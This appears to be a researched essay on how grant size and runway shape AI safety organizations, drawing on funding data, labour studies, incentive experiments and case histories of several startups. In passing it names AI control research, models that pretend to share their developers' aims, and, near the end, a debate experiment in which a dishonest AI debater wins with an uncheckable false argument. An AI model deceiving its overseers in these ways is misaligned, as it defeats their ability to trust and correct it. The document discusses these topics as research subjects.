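In its 2025 technical call, Open Philanthropy asked for interpretability benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a good interpretability method should be able to solve. It also asked for theory explaining why models generalize well in some cases and badly in others. A team can finish a benchmark, but nobody can say in advance when the theory will be complete. A team that has to promise a finished product in five years may therefore choose an easier question.

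Even a benchmark may need more work after the official end, because AI models improve and tests that were difficult in year two could be trivial by year five. A safety FRO that makes tests should budget for someone to update them, while one that makes a dataset of past events may need less updating.

Theorists could still use the FRO model for part of their work. For example, a team could translate a large body of existing results into Lean, so that other researchers and AI systems could check and build on them. For the open-ended part, a funder can give a research organization a lot of money without making it an FRO, as Coefficient did with Resolution.

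The Open Philanthropy call was open to both new and existing FROs, but its grants were typically at most $5 million. A full-sized FRO spending $667,000 a month would use that up in seven and a half months. A grant could have paid for a first stage, but founders would have had to find most of the money elsewhere.

### What established groups get

The largest multi-year awards in AI safety go mostly to groups that funders already know. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which did early work on AI control (limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were trying to) and on models that pretend to share their developers' aims. Epoch AI's award of $68 million over three years will help it roughly triple its capacity and start new programs on the economics of AI.

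Epoch's renewal is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years. Coefficient's average annual funding for Epoch will therefore rise from less than $8.5 million to about $22.7 million. Coefficient's staff had encouraged both groups to propose bigger plans.

The deadlines in the table again assume a six-month decision and a two-month reserve.

| Organization | Amount | Length | Average per month | Must apply by |
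|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical new group | $1.2M | 15.3 months | $78,000 | Month 7.3 |
| Largest Tailwind seed grant | $20M | 36 months | $556,000 | Month 28 |
| FRO with $40M | $40M | 60 months | $667,000 | Month 52 |
| Epoch AI | $68M | 36 months | $1.9M | Month 28 |
| Redwood Research | Over $70M | 24 months | Over $2.9M | Month 16 |

Redwood will have more than five times as much to spend each month as the best-funded Tailwind seed group, but its funding will last a year less. Coefficient therefore seems to give organizations with a track record much larger budgets, but not necessarily for longer. Redwood probably needs a long guarantee less than a new group does, because it already has a reputation and other funders can judge it by its published work.

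These awards suggest what a founder could ask for after a few good years, but not what she could get when she is new. They also suggest that she might have to negotiate separately for a longer term.

### Getting a team to the start

An FRO usually needs several specialists, but it can't pay them until a funder agrees to a very large award. Artemis, a planned $35 million FRO to develop better animal models than mice for medical research, never raised the money. Its founder, who writes as alexaraki, started the project in 2024 and closed it in December 2025 (*What I did right with Artemis*).

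Artemis had a team, advisers, a plan for its eventual end and criteria for deciding at each stage whether to continue. The founder had spent hundreds of hours on several dozen interviews with scientists and had left a job to raise money full-time. But the team had to stay "somewhat committed for an undefined period of time", which people with other options can't do forever. The founder suspects that many FROs fall apart before any philanthropist looks at them.

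Artemis is one case outside AI safety, and its founder says it failed for several reasons but does not specify them. It was also a deliberate attempt to start an FRO without Convergent in under a year. Still, any safety team that needed $35 million before it could begin would face the same difficulty.

An ordinary seed grant could help a small team test the idea and look for the rest of the funding. The hypothetical $1.2 million grant would give the team about 15 months to do this, for 3% of the cost of a $40 million FRO. Convergent wants more funding that gives a team just enough money to attempt the first problems and find out whether a full FRO is practical. The UK residency offers some of the same help, including a meeting with funders at the end.

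Founders who start small have to raise the larger sum while running the project. Marblestone and Gamick found this especially difficult for fast-moving FROs, so they try to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start.

### What a long commitment risks

A funder that commits five years of money may pick the wrong problem. Progress in AI can also make a good choice obsolete, as happened with ARIA's £18 million plan. An FRO that spends $40 million evenly over five years would have spent $12 million after 18 months. If its product were no longer needed by then, a go/no-go point could save much of the other $28 million.

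But the team would then have had only 18 months of assured funding. Each point where the funder may stop makes block funding more like a series of seed grants. The best compromise is probably to agree on a few technical reasons for stopping, such as a failed prototype or a free tool that does the same job, and to guarantee the money otherwise. The funder could then stop paying for an obsolete project but couldn't drop the team just because it had found something more exciting.

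UIDP notes that a fixed end date makes scientists' careers harder to plan, and that some projects need longer than five years. Staff who expect to lose their jobs may also leave early, when the team most needs them to finish the product and help outsiders use it. Convergent gives each FRO a committee of experts to help it find users and a permanent home for its work. A funder could also reserve $4 million of the $40 million, or about six months' spending, for the handover.

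Large awards also mean fewer projects. With the $40 million needed for one FRO, a funder could instead give 33 new groups $1.2 million each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million for 2026 wouldn't pay for two FROs of that size. In a young field where nobody knows which ideas will work, funders may well learn more from 33 attempts than from one.

The number of attempts matters less when the product requires a large team. Thirty-three groups of four people, each with its own plan, are unlikely to produce even one working piece of verification hardware. Funders can also combine the two approaches. With $100 million, a funder could give 13 teams $1.5 million each for a year and still have enough to turn the best two into $40 million FROs. Choosing two at the outset would save less than $20 million, but the funder would have to choose them from their proposals alone.

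## How does a short runway affect hiring and the founders' own time?

Most new AI safety organizations start with much less than the five years of funding an FRO gets. A founder with a year's funding has to ask people to leave jobs that would probably last longer, and must start looking for the next grant soon after the research begins. Studies of American university laboratories show that even a short gap in funding drives some staff away. The evidence from AI safety is mostly individual cases, and it's hard to tell how much of the trouble in them came from the short runway.

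### What a founder can promise

A short runway makes an organization's job offers worse every month, even if the research is going well, because sensible candidates ask how long the money for the job will last. At the hypothetical organization with the $1.2 million grant, a researcher who starts in month 5 can count on 11.3 months of funding. If the funder takes six months to decide on renewal, she may not find out whether she still has a job until two months before the money runs out. Someone who joins at the start of month 9 can count on about seven months.

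Candidates with another offer, a mortgage or children have the most reason to decline a job at an organization with a short runway, and they are often the experienced people a new team needs.

Bernstein, Townsend and Xu (2024), in *Flight to Safety*, studied how people used AngelList Talent, a recruitment site for startups, during the COVID-19 downturn. Individual job seekers shifted their applications toward more established startups. Less established startups received fewer and weaker applications, which eventually affected their hiring.

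NBER's *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Labor Supply to Startups* (2021) describes an earlier version of the study, which drew on the searches of 3.6 million job seekers. After the United States declared a national emergency, job seekers were 20% more likely to look for companies with more than 500 employees, even though large companies were advertising fewer jobs and small startups were advertising more. Job seekers also lowered the minimum salary they would accept. The researchers think people expected larger employers to offer better job security.

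A pandemic frightens everyone at once, though, whereas an AI safety group with nine months of funding may be recruiting while other jobs are plentiful. A candidate who could easily find another job has less reason to worry about losing this one.

Foreign researchers may have less choice. Inside Higher Ed describes a survey of 2,324 science and engineering PhDs from US universities. Foreign graduates were as likely as Americans to apply for startup jobs and get offers, but 56% less likely to work at a startup once they had an offer. Differences in visa sponsorship explained part of the gap, but attitudes to risk and pay didn't. In UC San Diego's *Visa Concerns Deter Foreign-Born PhDs from Working in Startups*, one of the researchers said that hiring is already a key challenge for young technology companies and that US visa policy makes it harder.

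A short runway probably makes the visa problem worse, although the survey didn't measure the effect of runway. An employer may spend months arranging a visa for a job that lasts only a year, and a worker whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country when the money runs out.

New teams inside existing organizations can avoid some of these difficulties. Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, recently built an eight-person alignment research team and offers visa sponsorship for the team's open roles.

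Apollo Research's experience is good evidence that a new group can recruit capable people without promising them several years of work. In 2023, when it had enough money for about a year, Apollo estimated that many more candidates met a reasonable standard than it could hire. The estimate doesn't cover people who never applied, however, and hiring may be harder now, since Coefficient Giving considers people scarcer than promising projects.

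### What happens when laboratories lose funding

The strongest evidence on staff comes from academic science. Many US biomedical laboratories depend on the R01, a renewable grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Sometimes the old grant ends before the renewal money arrives.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied about 4,200 staff in 600 laboratories that each had only one R01 grant. They linked universities' payment records to tax and earnings data and compared how careers changed in laboratories with and without a funding gap of more than 30 days.

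A funding gap raised the probability that a staff member wasn't working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies an increase from about 7.5% to 10.5%. For trainees, such as graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6.1 points. Staff who had a gap but kept working in the country earned about 20% less than staff whose funding had continued.

These were delays in funding, so the harm didn't depend on NIH judging the research to be bad. Tham and colleagues found no such effect in laboratories with more than one R01, presumably because another grant could pay people while the laboratory waited for the delayed one.

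Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, found that laboratories whose funding was delayed cut their total spending by half over the period from three months before the gap to a year after it, and by more than 90% in the worst month. Scientists with other grants coped better.

A new AI safety group with one funder is like a laboratory with one R01 grant, but has less protection. A professor usually keeps her job during a funding gap, and the university keeps the building open. If a small nonprofit runs out of money, the founders lose their salaries too.

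On the other hand, AI safety researchers can often find well-paid work elsewhere, so fewer of them may end up unemployed. But the field could still lose them. A researcher who left safety work for a job at an ordinary software company would count as employed in this kind of study.

Having several grants protects a team only if they don't all stop at once. In August 2026, Chao Deng reported in The Wall Street Journal on Bradley Moore, an oceanographer at UC San Diego with several federal grants. After funding delays, Moore let his team shrink from 18 people to 12 and hired one postdoctoral researcher instead of his usual four. An AI safety group faces a similar risk if two of its funders rely on the same donor.

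### Is job security cheaper than higher pay?

Ryan Carey argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that funders should offer two- to five-year grants to people with a track record. He thinks a stable income may often be cheaper to provide than a higher salary or a nicer office. Some people have never had a grant application turned down and would probably return money they didn't need, yet they still have to apply every year.

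Suppose a researcher costs $180,000 a year and there's a 90% chance that the funder would renew her grant for a second year. Promising that year in advance costs the funder $18,000 on average, because there's a 10% chance that it pays for a year it would otherwise have refused. A $15,000 raise for one year would cost the same once employment costs are included, and the researcher might well prefer the guarantee.

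If the chance of renewal were 50%, the promise would cost $90,000. Job security therefore costs a funder much less to give to people it already trusts than to newcomers. Carey accepted in the discussion that one-year grants seem fine for people early in their careers, who are more likely to need to switch projects. Experienced founders of a new organization fall in between, since the funder may trust them without knowing whether their idea will work.

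Replies to Carey were divided. A forum user named Austin pointed out that a funder who promises $300,000 to one senior person for three years can't give any of it to a better newcomer in the second or third year. He also thought that employers that offer very secure jobs, such as governments and big technology companies, tend to get the least out of each employee. That comparison is weak evidence, because those employers differ from small research groups in many other ways.

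S.E. Montgomery, another user, had lived on grants and said job security was a huge reason for moving away from them. Montgomery suggested multi-year grants that either side could end with notice. According to a third reply, an early employee of an Indian nonprofit said that starting with about five years of funding had transformed the organization's ability to carry out its plans. Aaron Scher mostly agreed with Carey but worried that long grants could keep people on projects they ought to drop.

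These are personal experiences and opinions, and forum readers are more likely than most people to want longer grants. The calculation matters more than the number of people on each side. A funder could estimate the cost of a longer commitment by checking how often it renews each kind of grant.

### Where the founders' time goes

Writing applications may take less time than founders fear. If five funders each required the 20 hours that Coefficient Giving estimates for a typical investigation, one founder would spend about two and a half working weeks on applications, which is tolerable in a 15-month grant.

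Planning around funding decisions can disrupt work more than writing the applications does. One participant in the discussion about Carey's proposal said that the holder of a one-year grant may need something to show after about six months. Another participant misjudged the funding situation, applied late, was unsuccessful and had to stop safety research temporarily. A record of hours spent on applications would not include either problem.

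Hiring also takes up the founders' time. For its new alignment team, Arcadia paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, and then had to grade the proposals. The payments came to about $10,000, a fifth of what the hypothetical founders spend in their first month. If researchers leave because their funding is about to end, the founders have to repeat much of this process.

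Practical help can free up some of a founder's time. BlueDot Impact gave the founder of Formation Research, a new AI safety group in London, a small grant and eight weeks of support while he worked out what the organization should do and applied for longer-term funding. BlueDot and Impact Ops, which provides administrative services, also helped with the legal and financial work, so that work took only about 5% of his time. But he still needed about nine months of full-time work to make solid progress, and he was still recruiting a founding team about a year and a half after his early funding applications. A three-month grant would have ended long before he knew whether the organization could work.

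### Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research wanted to automate AI safety research. A researcher would ask its platform to repeat an experiment with some change, and the platform would write the code, run the experiment and return a report.

Its founder finished a research training program in autumn 2024, quit his job as a machine-learning engineer and joined Catalyze Impact's incubator. He and a co-founder spent much of the first half of 2025 applying for grants from funders including ARIA, Open Philanthropy, SFF and Foresight. None of the applications succeeded, and he paid for computing out of his savings.

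In April, a funder reconsidered an earlier rejection, and Coordinal raised $125,000 on a SAFE. The founders formed a company partly because grantmakers took so long to reply.

More than half of the $125,000 had to cover computing and contractors. The founder says the rest couldn't pay two Bay Area salaries for more than six months. Even over six months, each founder would have received less than $5,300 a month before employment costs, which is below the bottom of Timaeus's pay range. They spent cautiously because they might change direction or need the money for experiments to show the next funder. They also weren't sure whether the co-founder, a Canadian, could work for the company.

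The two founders stopped working together in October. The remaining founder began working with someone else in November, but that partnership ended in late January 2026. He describes spending $5,000 a month of his savings while funders took six months to decide without contacting him. At that rate, a six-month wait would have cost him $30,000.

He then made a final attempt to show that the system worked by testing it on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from METR on which a score of 1 matches a reference solution. In a month, with about $30,000 of compute, the average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 by his own measurement, which leaves out some outliers.

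A friend who tried the app for ordinary users couldn't work out the interface, and the founder realized he was much further from a usable product than he'd thought. He was burned out and decided to stop unless somebody funded the work.

Coefficient Giving had shown interest in a related project to automate the replication of research. He sent it a one-year budget of $1 million, which included three engineers or researchers, contractors, a part-time operations chief and $250,000 for computing. By the time Coefficient declined in April, citing too little research experience, he had mostly moved on.

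### How much of this was the runway's fault?

The lack of money clearly did some of the damage. The founder used up his savings, had to keep fundraising, and worked as a manager, researcher and cloud engineer, often alone. He thinks he needed at least 6 to 12 months at a time without having to think about funding. The hypothetical $1.2 million organization would get only 7.3 months before it had to apply to a slow funder, so even a grant almost ten times the size of Coordinal's investment would barely have met that minimum.

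He also believes he should have run the RE-Bench experiments six to ten months earlier and left the platform for later, because funders respond to clear results. The experiments cost about a quarter of the $125,000, and the AI model he used came out in May 2025, soon after the investment. The short runway made him cautious, but Coordinal could probably have afforded the experiments that summer.

A larger grant wouldn't have fixed some of the other problems. He built the platform for himself and rarely showed it to anyone. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, soon did much of what his software did, and he thinks AI companies will usually build this kind of tool faster than an outside group can. He thinks both separations from his co-founders were right and doesn't blame them on money.

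Coefficient's reason for saying no is harder to classify. With a longer runway, he might have built the research record it wanted, or he might have spent the extra months adding features to the platform.

### Can a small grant do harm?

Coordinal's founder suggests that a grant too small for the work may be worse than none, because it lets founders keep trying without letting them succeed. This is plausible, partly because the grant covers only part of what an attempt costs. Suppose two founders who could each earn $150,000 elsewhere work for a year and spend $65,000 on computing and contractors. The attempt costs $365,000. A $125,000 grant covers about a third of that, and the founders bear the rest in lost earnings. The funder may therefore make many such grants without noticing how much talent the grants use up.

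The smallest workable grant depends on how quickly the next funder decides. Two founders on $70,000 each, plus 20% for employment costs and $5,000 a month for computing, spend $19,000 a month. If they need three months to get a result and the next funder takes six weeks to decide, they need about $86,000. If the funder takes six months, they need $171,000. A grant of $125,000 would therefore be enough only if the funder decided quickly. The two totals don't include a reserve or a sponsor's fee.

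A first grant of this size can be enough. Timaeus started with slightly more than Coordinal and soon raised several times as much. Luthien, from the same Catalyze program as Coordinal, also started small and had over a year of runway soon after the program ended.

Small grants also let founders find out cheaply that they don't work well together or that nobody wants what they're building. Some people in AI safety recommend that two to five people work together for six months before they start a permanent organization. If the trial goes badly, they can disband without having to lay off staff or end a lease. This approach suits questions that can be answered in six months and people who can easily return to their old jobs.

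A short runway can also help by forcing decisions. Running out of money made Coordinal face a decision it could have put off with more funding. If it had received $1 million in early 2025, it might have spent another year building tools that AI companies were about to release.

But the founder had savings, so the deadline came late. He spent roughly 18 months on the project, much of it unpaid. A short grant limits what the funder can lose, but a determined founder may keep working long after the money runs out.

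## Do short runways steer organizations away from slow, risky research?

A short runway may also change what founders choose to study. If they expect a funder to renew their grant only if they produce results within a year, they have a reason to pick work that will reliably do so, even if they think a slower or riskier project matters more. Economic theory and a laboratory experiment support this claim for cases where failure puts future funding at risk. There is much less evidence that longer grants alone lead researchers to take more risks.

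A short runway rules out some slow projects directly, but it discourages risky ones only if a failure makes renewal less likely. A team that spends three years building a dataset of AI agents misbehaving may be almost certain to finish it, but could have little to show after ten months. A two-month test of an odd idea for detecting deception will probably fail, and a short grant is long enough to find out.

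The founders with the hypothetical $1.2 million grant could still choose slow work. But if their funder took a long time to make decisions, they would have to ask for more money after about three months of research, based on how promising the work looked.

### When trying something new pays off

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models a researcher who works for two periods. In each, she can use a familiar method with a known chance of success or a new one with an unknown chance. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the familiar one. She can try it in the first period, then keep it if it works or go back to the familiar method if it doesn't.

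For example, suppose the familiar method has a 50% chance of producing a useful result each year. Half of new methods have an 80% chance each year and the other half never work, so an untested method has a 40% chance in its first year. Over two years of guaranteed funding, the familiar method produces one result on average. Trying a new method in the first year, then keeping it if it produces a result and switching to the familiar one if it doesn't, produces an average of 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5), or 1.02 results.

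If the funder stops after a year without a result, the last part of that sum disappears and the new method produces 0.72 results, compared with 0.75 for the familiar method. The table gives the same calculation for longer grants.

| Funding | Familiar method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 years, guaranteed | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 2 years, with the second only after a first-year result | 0.75 | 0.72 |
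| 3 years, guaranteed | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| 3 years, with the last two only after a first-year result | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 5 years, guaranteed | 2.50 | 2.88 |

A longer guarantee makes the new method more attractive because the team has more time to use it if it works. For the same reason, the new method stays slightly ahead when a first-year result brings two more years of funding. A generous renewal can partly offset the risk of losing the grant.

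But these figures assume that founders want as many results as possible. Founders who mainly want to keep the organization alive would choose the familiar method whenever renewal depends on the first year, because it gives them a 50% chance of renewal instead of 40%.

Manso then adds an employer who can't see which method the researcher is using and worries that she might not work at all. The best contract for encouraging the new method pays for later success but not for early success, because paying for early success would reward the familiar method. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for early failure. A series of short contracts can't reproduce this arrangement, and in some cases can't get the researcher to try the new method at all.

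In the model, the threat of being fired discourages the researcher from slacking, but it also makes the familiar method a safer choice for her. Which effect matters more depends partly on how hard or tedious she finds each method. Most founders of AI safety groups chose their problem and care about it, so their funders probably have less reason to worry about slacking than a typical employer does.

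Manso's model is about wages, whereas a grant usually pays salaries whether or not the research works. If the research fails, founders risk losing the next grant. Applied to them, Manso's result suggests that one failed year shouldn't end their funding and that later success should increase it.

### The lemonade stand

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso tested these ideas on 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard. Each person ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds and chose its location, recipe, color and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The most profitable location was near the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so people who moved there without changing much else earned less.

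Ederer and Manso paid one group a fixed wage and a second group half of its profits from every round. A third group received half of its profits from the last ten rounds only, so early failures did not reduce its pay. Two more groups had the same terms as the third, but the experimenters would end their participation after ten rounds if profits were too low. One of these two groups would receive a payment if that happened.

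| Payment | Found the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 40% |
| Share of later profits | 80% |
| Share of later profits, with a threat of stopping early | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment if stopped | 65% |

The threat of being stopped closely resembles a strict renewal deadline, and it removed most of the benefit of ignoring early failures. Paying people who were stopped restored more than half of that lost benefit. An exit grant might similarly reassure founders if the funder promised it at the start.

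People on a fixed wage explored a lot, but less systematically. Only 55% kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid for later profits. Tolerating failure therefore seems to work better when people also expect a reward for eventually succeeding.

The sessions lasted about an hour and participants earned $24 on average, so their careers were not at stake. The experiment was also designed so that a better approach existed. In safety research, a founder who abandons the familiar approach may find nothing, and the experiment can't show how often she should look for a new one.

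*Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* is a registered attempt, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, to repeat the experiment. It was due to end in April 2026, but the registry still lists it as ongoing. The entry's summary covers only the first three payment schemes, so the replication may not retest the threat of termination, the part of the experiment most relevant to grant renewals.

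### Hughes investigators and other scientists

In 1980, the biologist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH gave him the grant, and he spent almost all his effort on the third project anyway. It worked within four years and later earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. Capecchi wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't had strong data in time.

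Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story and ask whether other scientists would take more risks if failure were less dangerous. They studied investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity that typically appoints biomedical scientists for five years and renews them at least once. HHMI funds people instead of projects, so investigators can change direction freely. They consider the first review lenient, and those who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other sources.

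NIH's standard grants typically last three to five years and pay for a defined project. Reviewers often want preliminary results before they approve one, and they are much less forgiving of failure at renewal.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who had to rely mostly on funders such as NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI scientists before their appointment. HHMI investigators went on to publish 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations.

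The HHMI-funded scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. If HHMI had simply picked people who were about to become more successful, there would be no obvious reason for their failures to increase too. Their topics also became more novel, which fits the idea that they were taking bigger risks.

The study can't isolate the effect of longer funding, because HHMI investigators also had more freedom, better feedback and generous budgets. The prestige of the appointment may have attracted better students and more citations. Comparing longer and shorter HHMI appointments wouldn't solve the problem, because their length depended on rank: three years for assistant professors, five for associate professors and seven for full professors.

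HHMI also didn't choose investigators at random. Its jury looked for scientists who had already produced an important paper without their former supervisor, and weighting can't fully correct for what the jury saw in them. Few first-time founders have a comparable record, so a funder that gave them HHMI's terms would probably get more flops per success than HHMI did.

### Changing only the size and length of a grant

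In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used hypothetical grants to isolate the effect of grant length. They surveyed 4,175 US professors and offered each a grant of a random size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and a random length, between two and ten years. The professors could spend the money on any research, and they chose from a list of five the two most important changes it would let them make.

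Longer grants made professors more likely to choose riskier projects, but only if they had tenure. Longer grants also made professors in general less concerned with working fast. Both effects were small when Myers and Tham scaled them to realistic differences between grants, of about 15% to 30%. The share of professors choosing a given strategy then changed by only one or two percentage points.

The professors also cared much more about money than time. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to have another year to spend the rest. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do.

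These results are strong evidence against the idea that a longer grant is enough to produce bolder research. A new founder has no tenure, and professors without tenure didn't become more willing to take risks when the hypothetical grant was longer. They would still have needed results to keep their jobs.

But a new nonprofit often depends on one grant, while a professor's salary and laboratory usually don't. The professors already expected an average of about $430,000 in guaranteed research funding over the next five years. Three years of funding would also give a founder three years of job security, which the hypothetical grants didn't give untenured professors. So founders might respond more strongly than those professors did.

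The survey also didn't include grants shorter than two years, so it can't show what happens when a one-year grant becomes a three-year grant, which is a far larger change than 30%. Only about 3% of the professors who received the survey completed it, although they resembled the rest in their publications and funding. Respondents may also have described themselves as more or less adventurous than they would be with real money.

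Smaller hypothetical grants made professors more likely to choose new directions, and larger ones made them more likely to expand existing projects. This could be an argument for small first grants, but a new organization has few existing projects to expand, so the size of its grant may affect its choice of topic much less.

### What happened in AI safety

Apart Research runs short research competitions and helps people around the world become AI safety researchers. In 2025, it tried to raise $954,800 in 21 days, enough to support eight staff for about a year, and warned that it might have to disband the team if it fell short. Explaining how it got into this position, Apart said that an organization trying to be easy to fund would arguably concentrate on topics that already had attention and open calls for proposals. Apart preferred to look for neglected topics.

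Apart's account is evidence that founders feel pressure to follow funders' interests, but not that the pressure changes their agendas, because Apart says it kept its own even when its money was about to run out. Apart was asking for donations at the time, so it had a reason to present its choices as principled. It had also been building its team for two and a half years, so this wasn't a first grant.

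Apart didn't blame impatient funders, either. It said that money for specific research projects was fairly easy to get, but that funding for the organization as a whole and its work with new researchers was scarce. It also said that the Long-Term Future Fund had rated its application highly but couldn't afford to fund it. A longer previous grant would have postponed these problems, but wouldn't have made more funders interested in that kind of work.

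Funders sometimes state which research they prefer. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in its 2025 technical call and marked eight as favorites. Most of these involved experiments on existing language models, such as looking for inputs that make them misbehave. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for three other areas: new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligent AI, conceptual work on AI risk, and new kinds of language model that would be easier to understand. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid these three.

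A founder who dropped her moonshot after seeing that list might have done the same if the grants had lasted five years. The funder's preferences would then have left the field with many short experiments and few moonshots, and an observer could easily blame short runways.

Open Philanthropy was willing to consider theory. One of its favorite areas, estimating the chance of rare misbehavior from a model's internal structure, is fairly theoretical, and it set no special bar for theory about how models generalize. It said its list favored areas its evaluators knew, so some good ideas may have faced a high bar only because nobody on the staff could judge them.

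The way funders combine reviewers' opinions can also make research more cautious, however long the grants are. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* that science agencies usually average their reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high scores from everyone. For example, a proposal that scores 9, 9 and 3 out of 10 loses to one that scores 8, 8 and 7, even though two of the three reviewers preferred it.

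However, a short runway can make a funder's preferences matter more. Over three years, a team on annual grants has to satisfy its funder three times, rather than once as with a three-year grant. If the funder prefers quick experiments, the team on annual grants will probably think about that preference far more often. Coordinal's founder later wished he had thought more about funders' preferences.

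Timaeus shows that a small first grant doesn't always prevent theoretical work. It used its $143,000 to start applying singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, to AI alignment. But Timaeus is known because it succeeded, and founders who gave up similar ideas before applying left no record.

A funder could find out how much runway matters by choosing a group of new teams, then randomly giving some one year of funding and others three, with the same monthly budget. If the three-year teams chose slower or riskier projects than the one-year teams, the funder's preferences couldn't explain the difference, because the funder approved all the teams before assigning grant lengths.

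### Does AI progress make long projects pointless?

Supporters of short grants argue that AI safety priorities change too quickly for long plans, and ARIA's abandoned £18 million award is a good example. A one-year grant also makes a team reconsider whether its project still makes sense, and the team might get useful advice from the funder when it reapplies.

Early feedback matters in Manso's model too, because a researcher who doesn't know how she is doing may waste time on a bad idea. But a funder can give feedback without threatening to end the grant, and frequent renewals don't guarantee useful advice. HHMI's investigators got detailed criticism at their reviews and at annual meetings, while NIH gave its scientists no meaningful feedback between applications. Apart complained of shallow reviews and said it often had good answers to funders' doubts but heard about those doubts only after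 a rejection.

An unusual argument for short grants is that AI may transform the world before a long project ends. Suppose there's a 20% chance each year that AI developments will make any unfinished safety project useless. A one-year project then has an 80% chance of finishing in time, and a five-year project 33%.

In five years, a team could complete either one five-year project or five one-year projects in a row. If there were no risk of running out of time, the five-year project would have to be worth five times as much as a one-year project to justify choosing it. At a 5% annual risk, it would have to be worth about 5.6 times as much, and at 20%, more than eight times as much. So the argument is strong only for people who expect dramatic changes within a few years.

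Short AI timelines would be a reason to favor projects that finish soon, but those projects don't require short grants. A team with three years of funding can run three one-year projects without stopping to raise money. If time is short, a six-month wait for a renewal decision would also do more damage.

Coefficient Giving seems to agree. It has a team planning for transformative AI to arrive within the next few years, but still offers new groups up to three years of funding. It thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer, and its other AI teams plan for a range of possible dates.

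### Can theory be fast enough?

Resolution argues that AI can speed up slow theoretical research. If AI agents produce thousands of ideas and experiments, people need a way to tell real progress from work that only looks convincing. Theory helps because a proof, or even a rough version of one, can rule out many bad ideas before anyone tests them. Experiments can then catch mistakes in the theory.

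It gives two reasons to think this has recently become possible. AI coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, so they can now run many experiments themselves. AI models have also begun to do original mathematics, and have disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time, because AI models still lack the judgment to choose good questions and definitions, and their mistakes can be hard to find. Its doubts deserve more weight than its optimism, because it had raised large sums for this plan and still hopes to raise more.

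Even if Resolution is right, its argument offers little help to a founder with a small first grant, because Resolution says that automating research takes engineering and computing on a scale that small nonprofits struggle to afford. Resolution itself plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. But it hopes to share its tools with other organizations where security allows, which could eventually let a small theory group produce results before its renewal deadline.

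Another reply is that quick experiments on today's models may miss the problems that matter most. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, told the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that today's models can keep up a debate for only a few turns before their reasoning breaks down. A superintelligent model wouldn't have that weakness, so experiments on today's models are weak evidence about whether debate would keep such a model honest. Researchers can still describe a superintelligent debater mathematically and ask what would go wrong.

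Irving's own example suggests that a research program may need both kinds of work. At OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes to run debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Her team quickly fixed several flaws in the rules, then found that a dishonest debater could win with a false argument so complicated that neither side could locate the error.

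A team could have found the early flaws, and probably this one too, on a one-year grant. But Irving says researchers still have no good solution to it. A founder working on that problem today could show a funder plenty of failed attempts after a year, and would need the funder to see the value in them.
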